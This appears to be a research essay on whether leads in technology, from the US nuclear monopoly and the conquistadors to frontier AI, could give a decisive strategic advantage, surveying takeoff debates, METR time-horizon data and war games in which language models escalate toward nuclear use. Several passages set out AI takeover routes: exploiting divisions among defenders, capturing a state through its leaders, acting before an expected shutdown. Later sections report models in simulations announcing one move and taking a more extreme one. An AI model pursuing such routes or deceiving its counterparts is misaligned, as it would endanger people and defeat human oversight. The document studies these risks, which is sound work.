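In the first two or three years of its nuclear monopoly, the United States could have destroyed several cities, but it could not have conquered the Soviet Union or protected Western Europe. The monopoly is often cited as a decisive strategic advantage that the United States chose not to use, but for those years this overstates the role of American restraint.

The United States came closer to a decisive advantage in 1948 and 1949. It might well have won a long war, since it could keep building bombs while its enemy had none. But the Soviet Union could have occupied much of Europe during such a war. So the nuclear monopoly probably never gave the United States a decisive advantage, although it might have if it had lasted longer.

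The United States was probably closer to a decisive advantage after it lost its nuclear monopoly. In 1953 it had 1,169 warheads, many times the Soviet total, along with better bombers and more bases, but it still did not attack. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection to such a war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe.

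The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get its first bomb in the middle of 1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. A government that planned to wait until its advantage was overwhelming could easily have waited too long.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the current American lead in AI with the years of the American nuclear monopoly. He finds American restraint in the late 1940s striking, but thinks China may not trust the United States to repeat it and may act first, perhaps by asserting control over trade with Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

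Another participant in the reading group said that the United States would probably have refused a 50/50 gamble between global dominance and destruction. An AI that cared only about expected value might have accepted it.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The United States already had the world's largest economy in 1945, so its nuclear monopoly is weak evidence of what a small group could do with a technological lead. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century are more relevant. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses them to argue that an AI might take over the world without godlike technology or a large share of the world's resources.

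Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He marched to Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants, and took the emperor hostage. The city rose against the Spaniards in 1520 and drove them out, killing many of them. Cortés returned the next year with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and captured the city. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too.

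Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war. He invited the emperor to a meeting, captured him in an ambush, and gave orders through him for months. After killing him, Pizarro ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital.

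The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean, which then carried most of the world's trade. Some of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. Spain had recently conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had spent a century taking ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Incas had no reason to expect a few visitors to kidnap their emperor in the middle of his army.

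### Disease, allies and failed expeditions

Several readers objected that European diseases were the main reason for the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had been in Mexico for about a year, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that he still had to fight a huge army to take the city. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

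These replies explain the fall of Tenochtitlán well, but they are weaker on why Spain kept its empire. Epidemics killed most of the native population over the following century, which made it much harder for former allies to throw the Spanish out. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and so helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlán. The rest were local allies, which undercuts the image of a few hundred men defeating millions. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) argues that native allies, disease and steel weapons explain far more of the Spanish victory than the genius of a few commanders. Many of the allies were fighting their own war against the Aztecs, and the Spanish gave them a chance to win it.

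Kokotajlo thinks this strengthens the comparison with AI. In Grace's reading group, he suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which an AI advises one faction and somehow ends up in charge. The conquests show that divisions among the defenders can make up for an invader's small numbers. They also suggest a defence, since Cortés would probably have failed if the Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, had turned him away.

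Kokotajlo denies choosing only successful conquests as his cases, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Before he had heard of Afonso, he also predicted that he would find a third conqueror from the same period. But he was looking for a success, and there were plenty of failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The Mapuche kept the Spanish out of southern Chile for centuries. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513, which left his enemies a trade route through the Red Sea.

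Cortés landed in Mexico without a decisive strategic advantage, and he nearly lost everything in 1520. He became able to dominate Mexico during the conquest, by recruiting allies and capturing leaders. This counts against the assumption that an AI would wait until it was sure to win. Cortés had set out against orders and faced arrest if he gave up, so he had as little to lose as an AI that expected its developers to shut it down.

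### Why new technologies take time to win wars

The conquistadors already had their advantages when they arrived, but many of the most important technologies have taken much longer to help armies. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2021) that AI will probably resemble electricity in this respect. Both are general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy and keep improving as people find new ones.

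Ding and Dafoe contrast general-purpose technologies with narrower inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect many military activities, but only after a long delay. Much of the benefit is indirect, because the technology makes civilian industry more productive and industry then supplies the armed forces. The advantage therefore goes to countries that can use the technology widely, which may not include the one that invented it.

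New technologies can take decades to produce most of their benefits because users have to develop equipment and reorganize their work around them. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories did not get most of the benefit of electricity until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Armies and navies likewise had to develop radios and electrical equipment for ships, and train people to maintain them.

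If AI follows this pattern, a country with the best model might gain little before its rivals caught up. Even the atomic bomb, a much narrower technology, took years to become a usable force. The United States had to build reactors, train assembly teams and modify aircraft, and it still had not met its own target when its monopoly ended.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

AI may be able to do much of the work of redesigning the organisations that use it, by writing software, planning new procedures, training staff and designing equipment, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. AI can also run on computers that armies already have, and a new model can reach thousands of users in a day. Ferguson notes that Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, wants the American military to deploy new models within 30 days of their public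 release.

The gain from AI depends on how much of the work it can speed up. Suppose an army needs ten years to make full use of a new technology: six for design, software and training, and four for manufacturing and field trials. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the process still takes 4.6 years, and a country with a three-year lead would lose it before finishing. If AI also halved the time for manufacturing and trials, the total would fall to 2.6 years, and the country could make full use of the technology while it was still ahead.

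The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows that a military can still face delays when AI speeds up targeting. According to Ferguson, the Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with AI helping to find and select them, though he thinks press reports exaggerated AI's role. The campaign used up weapons that would take many months to replace, and finding targets faster made the missile shortage worse. AI also provided no good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones.

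A misaligned AI could avoid some of these delays, because it would not have to convince generals to trust it or wait for a legislature to approve a budget. But it would still need weapons, factories and electricity. Its quickest route might be to gain control of an existing state through its leaders, as Pizarro did. An army that had already spent ten years connecting its weapons to AI would be especially useful to it.

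### The limits of historical analogy

These cases show that a small group with a partial lead can sometimes dominate a much larger society, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, a historian would need a list of all large gaps in power, including those that led to failed invasions or to no invasion. The list would include Japan, which was far behind the Western powers when American warships arrived in 1853. Japan copied their industry and weapons, kept its independence and defeated Russia in 1905.

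None of these conquests was global. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated one empire, and Afonso held ports while large states survived inland. Other powers could still limit what Spain and Portugal did. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, but this is only weak evidence that an AI could not, because until recently nobody could reach all of it.

The evidence about restraint comes from an even smaller sample. The United States held back against the Soviet Union, but it had bombed two Japanese cities within a month of its first nuclear test. It acted differently partly because it was already at war with Japan, and partly because of what Truman had learned since the bombings. Neither factor gives much reason to expect restraint from an AI, which might not share Truman's horror at killing civilians.

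An AI would also differ from earlier conquerors such as Cortés. It could copy itself, whereas Cortés had to wait for ships to bring replacements for his dead soldiers. But it would depend on its opponents for chips and electricity in a way that Cortés, who could live on local maize, did not. People are also building AI themselves, whereas the Aztecs knew nothing about the Spaniards until they arrived.

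## Measured leads and models of how they grow

The Spanish and the Aztecs had developed apart for thousands of years before they met. AI companies read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and buy similar chips, so it is much harder for one to get far ahead. People have disputed since at least 2018 whether any of them could do so.

### Do rivals stay close?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that AI would probably transform the world gradually, though his idea of gradual is still very fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

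Christiano reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would be nearly as useful. He therefore expects that before anyone builds an AI that could have taken over the world as it was in 2018, other people will already be using slightly weaker ones in companies, laboratories and armies, and the leader will have to beat rivals that have last year's AI. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a major exception to this pattern.

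In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted gradual progress for the sake of argument but still estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Several times in the past 300 years, he thought, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months should be enough.

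He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. But a Germany sent back to 1910 would have lost the foreign trade that supplied its army. His naval example is stronger, since by 1860 iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete.

A project can lead even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can publish a discovery or keep it secret, and every project can use all published discoveries. The project with the most secrets therefore has access to the most knowledge.

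### Leaks, purchases and compute

Christiano and others questioned whether a project could keep its secrets and still pay its bills.

Kokotajlo expected technological progress to speed up much more than spying, because spies would still be humans stealing from human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. A rival that stole an AI project's code would also need time to learn how to use it, although its own AIs might help.

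Christiano thought secrecy would cost too much. A company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on developing more, so a company that keeps its technology to itself should fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that AI projects can go for years without a profit, as Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had done. That would be harder in an economy growing extremely fast, because investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later.

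A company can partly avoid this problem by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine and leading AI companies now do routinely. But rivals can train their own models on the answers they buy. They can also learn from announcements. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. A government could instead tax the whole growing economy and spend the money on a secret project.

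They also disagreed about compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Christiano argued that a project with more compute than everyone else combined would account for a large share of the world's spending, and so would be more like a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo had meant only that the leader would have more than any other single project. Christiano answered that if being somewhat larger brought an enormous advantage, investors would be making a gigantic mistake by not pooling their money.

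Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about countries than about companies. Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo thought a company might gain control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods rather than war, probably after its own AIs had taken over the company.

### How a lead shrinks

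Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument that none of his critics had noticed. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the leader has 30 important secrets and its rival learns ten a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the rival learns 100 a year, and the same 30 secrets put the leader less than four months ahead. The leader would need 300 secrets to stay three years ahead.

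He compares the two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This case represents projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, as published research helps both projects, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

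A six-month lead is worth more when progress is faster, but it is harder to keep. Whether the leader keeps it depends on how much of its progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage.

The correction may go too far, because a lead in ideas could matter in itself. If one of the leader's 30 secrets is a way to blind enemy radar, the method works whether the rival is three years or four months behind. But a four-month lead leaves much less time to turn the secret into a weapon and use it.

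### When AI does the research

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on a feedback loop that Forethought's Tom Davidson divides into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI does more research work, more work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The second stage is weak if researchers run short of compute for experiments, because extra work then adds little. The third is weak if improvements become much harder to find.

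Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability raises the total research effort by 60%, but each doubling takes 40% more work than the last. Each doubling then takes 12.5% less time than the one before (1.4/1.6 = 0.875). If the first takes a year, ten take just under six years. But if each doubling takes 80% more work than the last, progress slows and ten doublings take almost 18 years. A modest change in how quickly research gets harder can decide whether there is an intelligence explosion.

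An intelligence explosion would make a short lead much more valuable. A project that is three months ahead has about 1.4 times its rival's ability if ability doubles every six months, and eight times if it doubles every month. If the rival goes through the same explosion three months later, the leader's best chance of taking over may last only a few weeks or months.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

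A country might gain a decisive advantage by growing until its economy dwarfed all the others, without attacking anyone. Forethought's 2025 analysis of this possibility deliberately leaves out military responses.

If every country grows by the same steady percentage, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which then produce more output. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

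Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time and k measures how strongly size increases growth. At any moment, the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two trading blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001 per year. At first they grow at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
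|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon after that, the formula gives the larger bloc infinite output, which is impossible. The larger bloc's share rises by only 9 percentage points in the first ten years, and by another 29 in the next six and a half, when growth is much faster. If growth levelled off in year 10, the bloc's share would stop at 69%. The result therefore depends heavily on extremely fast growth. Forethought thinks machines might eventually be able to double their numbers within weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

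Forethought then considers several objections. One is that a large trading bloc can outgrow a single country. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75% would outgrow it if they traded freely among themselves. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, and the United States and its allies already have that much. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The estimate makes sense if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, which would change the ratio from 25 to 75 into 200 to 75.

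No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on specialised companies in many places. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the United States with the same share as before. The temporary loss could seem worth it if output would soon be doubling every year. But the losses might not be equal. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost only half, its share would fall to 50%, and it would no longer produce more than the rest of the world combined.

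Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting what others had invented. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might tell German workers how to build robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made the US richer.

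That would take unusual determination. Forethought thinks it might come from an American-led alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries and extended its existing controls on chip exports, or from a small group that had seized power in a coup. Secrets might also be easier to keep if AIs did nearly all the research, because fewer people would know them.

A coalition might also hesitate to outgrow everyone else because doing so would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this worry would stop a coalition with a strong shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away.

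Claiming resources in space could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have resources that nobody on Earth could match. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its economy, the leader's share wouldn't grow, but others could no longer catch up just by copying its technology.

A single company would find this much harder. In Forethought's example, a company has a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of machinery, and nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of machinery and other physical capital. If the company's machines doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end of the nine months. If they doubled once a year, roughly the rate Forethought expects soon after AI can do all human work, it would have about $1.7 trillion.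 Forethought later added that the faster rate was more plausible if AI had first gone through an intelligence explosion.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, but is unsure whether any country would. The analysis leaves out military responses, which makes this route look easier than it is, because rivals would have plenty of warning and a reason to start a preventive war.

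### What a few months are worth

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Time horizons are growing faster than they used to. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 135 days for the first part of 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reported that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

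A lead in months can be converted into a ratio of time horizons by raising 2 to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time:

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 135 days | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

At the latest rate, a project that is a year ahead can do tasks about ten times as long as its rival can. At the older rate, the same gap would have required a lead of almost two years. But Kokotajlo's correction applies here too. A rival that was seven months behind at the older rate had half the leader's time horizon. If it still has half, it is now 3.6 months behind.

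The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, none of which changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Even a 10% error would put the value of a one-year lead between 8 and 13. The horizons themselves are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives one model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With uncertainty that large, it can be hard to tell which of two leading models is ahead.

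### How far ahead is anyone?

The gap between the United States and China looks largest in hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. The estimate compares only two sites, so the national gap could be larger or smaller. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia.

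The gap in models is smaller. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best public American models. If the lag were four months, the American models' time horizon would be about 2.2 times that of the Chinese models. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead may be larger than a comparison of public models suggests.

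A gap could widen quickly if AI sped up research at one laboratory but not at another. METR examined this kind of speedup at Anthropic in October 2026. It found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

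A company that doubled its pace would gain a year, every year, on a rival that kept to the old pace and copied nothing. At 1.3 times the old pace, it would gain less than four months a year, and at three times, two years.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that work had taken no time and everything else had gone at the usual speed, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude probably sped up some of the other 74% too, so this estimate is compatible with METR's.

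Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

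Both statements could be true. AI might be essential to keeping progress at its usual pace as improvements get harder to find, without speeding it up. The two companies might also be measuring different things. But if Anthropic's research really has doubled in speed and Google's has not, their relative positions could change a great deal within a year.

Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, and as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. The extra research labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a matching acceleration in the supply of compute. That counts against the view that labour is useless without more compute, but compute shortages could still slow progress later. He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion.

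### Why task length is not power

An AI with ten times the time horizon of another does not necessarily have ten times the power. METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, with no opponent trying to stop the AI. An army's success also depends on missiles, fuel, allies and what the enemy does.

Even among METR's tasks, equal ratios between time horizons do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

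AI also does better on tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A commander must judge an enemy's intentions from incomplete information, and may not find out whether the judgement was right until it is too late.

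In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's test results with data that OpenAI and Google had published about ordinary work inside their companies, which is messier than a test. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap was also growing, so a year's lead on the test may amount to much less than a factor of ten in practice.

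A small lead in ability could decide a conflict, and a large one could be useless, depending on how hard the relevant tasks are. Suppose one AI can handle 20-hour tasks and another can handle 200-hour tasks. If finding a flaw in a defence network takes 10 hours, both can probably find it. If it takes 100 hours, perhaps only the second can, and if it takes 1,000 hours, probably neither can.

### Two companies, one kind of discovery

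On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found flaws of this kind in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. They don't affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which governments had adopted in case quantum computers broke the old ones, and the companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) connects them to a warning the US National Security Agency had issued three days earlier.

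The announcement supports Christiano's view that rivals stay close, because neither company was far enough ahead to have this kind of discovery to itself for long. But the companies haven't said when each made its discovery or whether they found the same weaknesses, so the gap could have been days or months. Both also told the US government before the public, and probably before most other governments knew, which could have given the US a lead over other countries even if the two companies were level with each other.

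Kokotajlo had predicted that leading AI companies would "go quiet" as progress sped up. They still advertise and sell their models, but they have become more secretive about the most dangerous abilities. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks on two cryptographic methods in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Neither attack affected any system in use. But in December both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

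A secret flaw can stay useful to an attacker long after the target discovers it too, because the target needs time to replace its systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If a country discovers a flaw four months after an attacker does and then needs a year to replace its systems, the attacker could read some of its messages for 16 months. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this period is the sum of the lag and the defence time, so a four-month lead in AI can give an attacker an advantage that lasts much longer than four months.

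## Simulated conflicts and real incidents with AI agents

Measuring one rival's lead over another does not show how either would behave in a crisis. Researchers have studied this with games, first with human players and then with language models. In July 2026, AI agents attacked other people's computer systems during tests, which gave researchers some real cases to study.

### Games with human players

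In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams act as governments such as the United States and China or as developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete to build AI that would radically transform the world. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got stricter rules a year later. Facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and repeatedly saw races make the imaginary world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

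In a game like this, whether a team's lead is decisive depends on how much power the rules give to advanced AI. The designers set those rules in advance, so a win for the leading team is not evidence that the same lead would win in reality. The games are more informative about negotiation, because the players decide for themselves whether to trust one another. But the lessons about negotiation depend on what the facilitators remembered and thought important, and players may take more risks than real ministers would because only a game is at stake.

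Participants in RAND's exercises recommend a response to a crisis written by the designers and face no opposing team. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which participants play senior officials advising the US president on national security. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) use the same format for another scenario, Two Moonshots, in a companion report with the same main title. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

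In such exercises, all the players advise the same government, so none can gain a decisive advantage over another. The scenario's writers decide in advance what the AI or foreign rival will do. The exercises can expose gaps in a government's plans, but they cannot show how likely the emergency is or who would win.

### A nuclear crisis between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since surpassed by newer models. One state had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, the other had a larger army and 347 warheads, and neither could count on disarming the other.

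Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time and had about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked these on a scale that the models could not see. Nuclear alerts and displays began at 125, tactical nuclear strikes at 450 and threats of a strategic attack at 850, while all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Occasionally an "accident" made a nuclear action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident.

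Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out games against copies.)

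The models escalated readily. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of the games, and the level of strategic threats in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even the one that was only a minimal concession. The most conciliatory move any model made was returning to its starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

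The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it covers every action at 450 or above, including strategic threats and final warnings. In one game, Claude chose a strategic threat partly because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

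### How much did the rules decide?

Much of this escalation follows from the game's scoring rules. On each turn, the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and gains more when the gap between the two actions is larger. A lead of five points wins the game. In one game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright, which required a swing of almost nine points. A real threat would be unlikely to reverse a crisis so completely and so fast.

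In Payne's game, fighting damaged both sides' forces, but territory decided who won. War destroys part of the prize in the bargaining model, but it destroyed no territory in the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no compromise could improve both sides' scores. The rules also gave the AI models no way to sign a settlement. Their refusal to make concessions is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if a deal could leave both sides better off.

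The rules don't fully explain the outcomes, which also differed between pairs of models. In a dispute over an alliance, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear alerts and displays, even though one was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in the same scenario, and their game ended in 16 turns.

There is some evidence that models cooperate more in other games. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when this put them at a severe disadvantage, while Gemini exploited cooperative opponents.

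Payne's study has no human players for comparison, and people might also have escalated under the same rules. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that year that several models tended to escalate in simpler simulated conflicts. Both 2024 studies used models that are now long out of date.

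### Bluffs, deadlines and early strikes

The models often did something other than what they had announced. At low levels of escalation, Claude's action matched its announcement 84% of the time, but at the middle levels, between 200 and 500, its action was more extreme than its announcement 70% of the time. This is the opposite of an ordinary bluff, in which a player threatens more than it intends to do. GPT-5.2 sometimes bluffed in the ordinary sense, and in one game it announced an action ranked 350 but took one ranked 80. Gemini kept to its announcements only half the time.

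Payne describes this deception as spontaneous, but the format encouraged it. Each model had to state its announcement and its action separately and judge how credible its opponent was. Each side received the other's announcement only after both had moved, so the announcements could not prevent a clash on the same turn.

In every game about shifts in power, a model argued for acting before its opportunity disappeared, which is the kind of reasoning that leads to early attacks. But the models were at least partly following a cue. The aggressor's scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited it as a reason to press on.

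Deadlines had the most striking effect. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, and its median peak escalation was 175. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median peak was 900. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of all six wins falling in the games that had them. But some of the deadline games were also about regime survival or fear of a first strike, which might make a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

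The change fits the attack threshold, since a side that is certain to lose when time runs out loses nothing by gambling. GPT-5.2's behaviour without a deadline fits less well, because the model kept losing ground when it could have escalated. Payne suspects that training on human feedback taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that only the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. Testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have made it seem much more peaceful than it was.

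Having more nuclear weapons did not help a model much if its opponent expected it never to use them. By Payne's account, GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models despite having stronger nuclear forces. Nuclear actions in general made opponents back down only 25% of the time.

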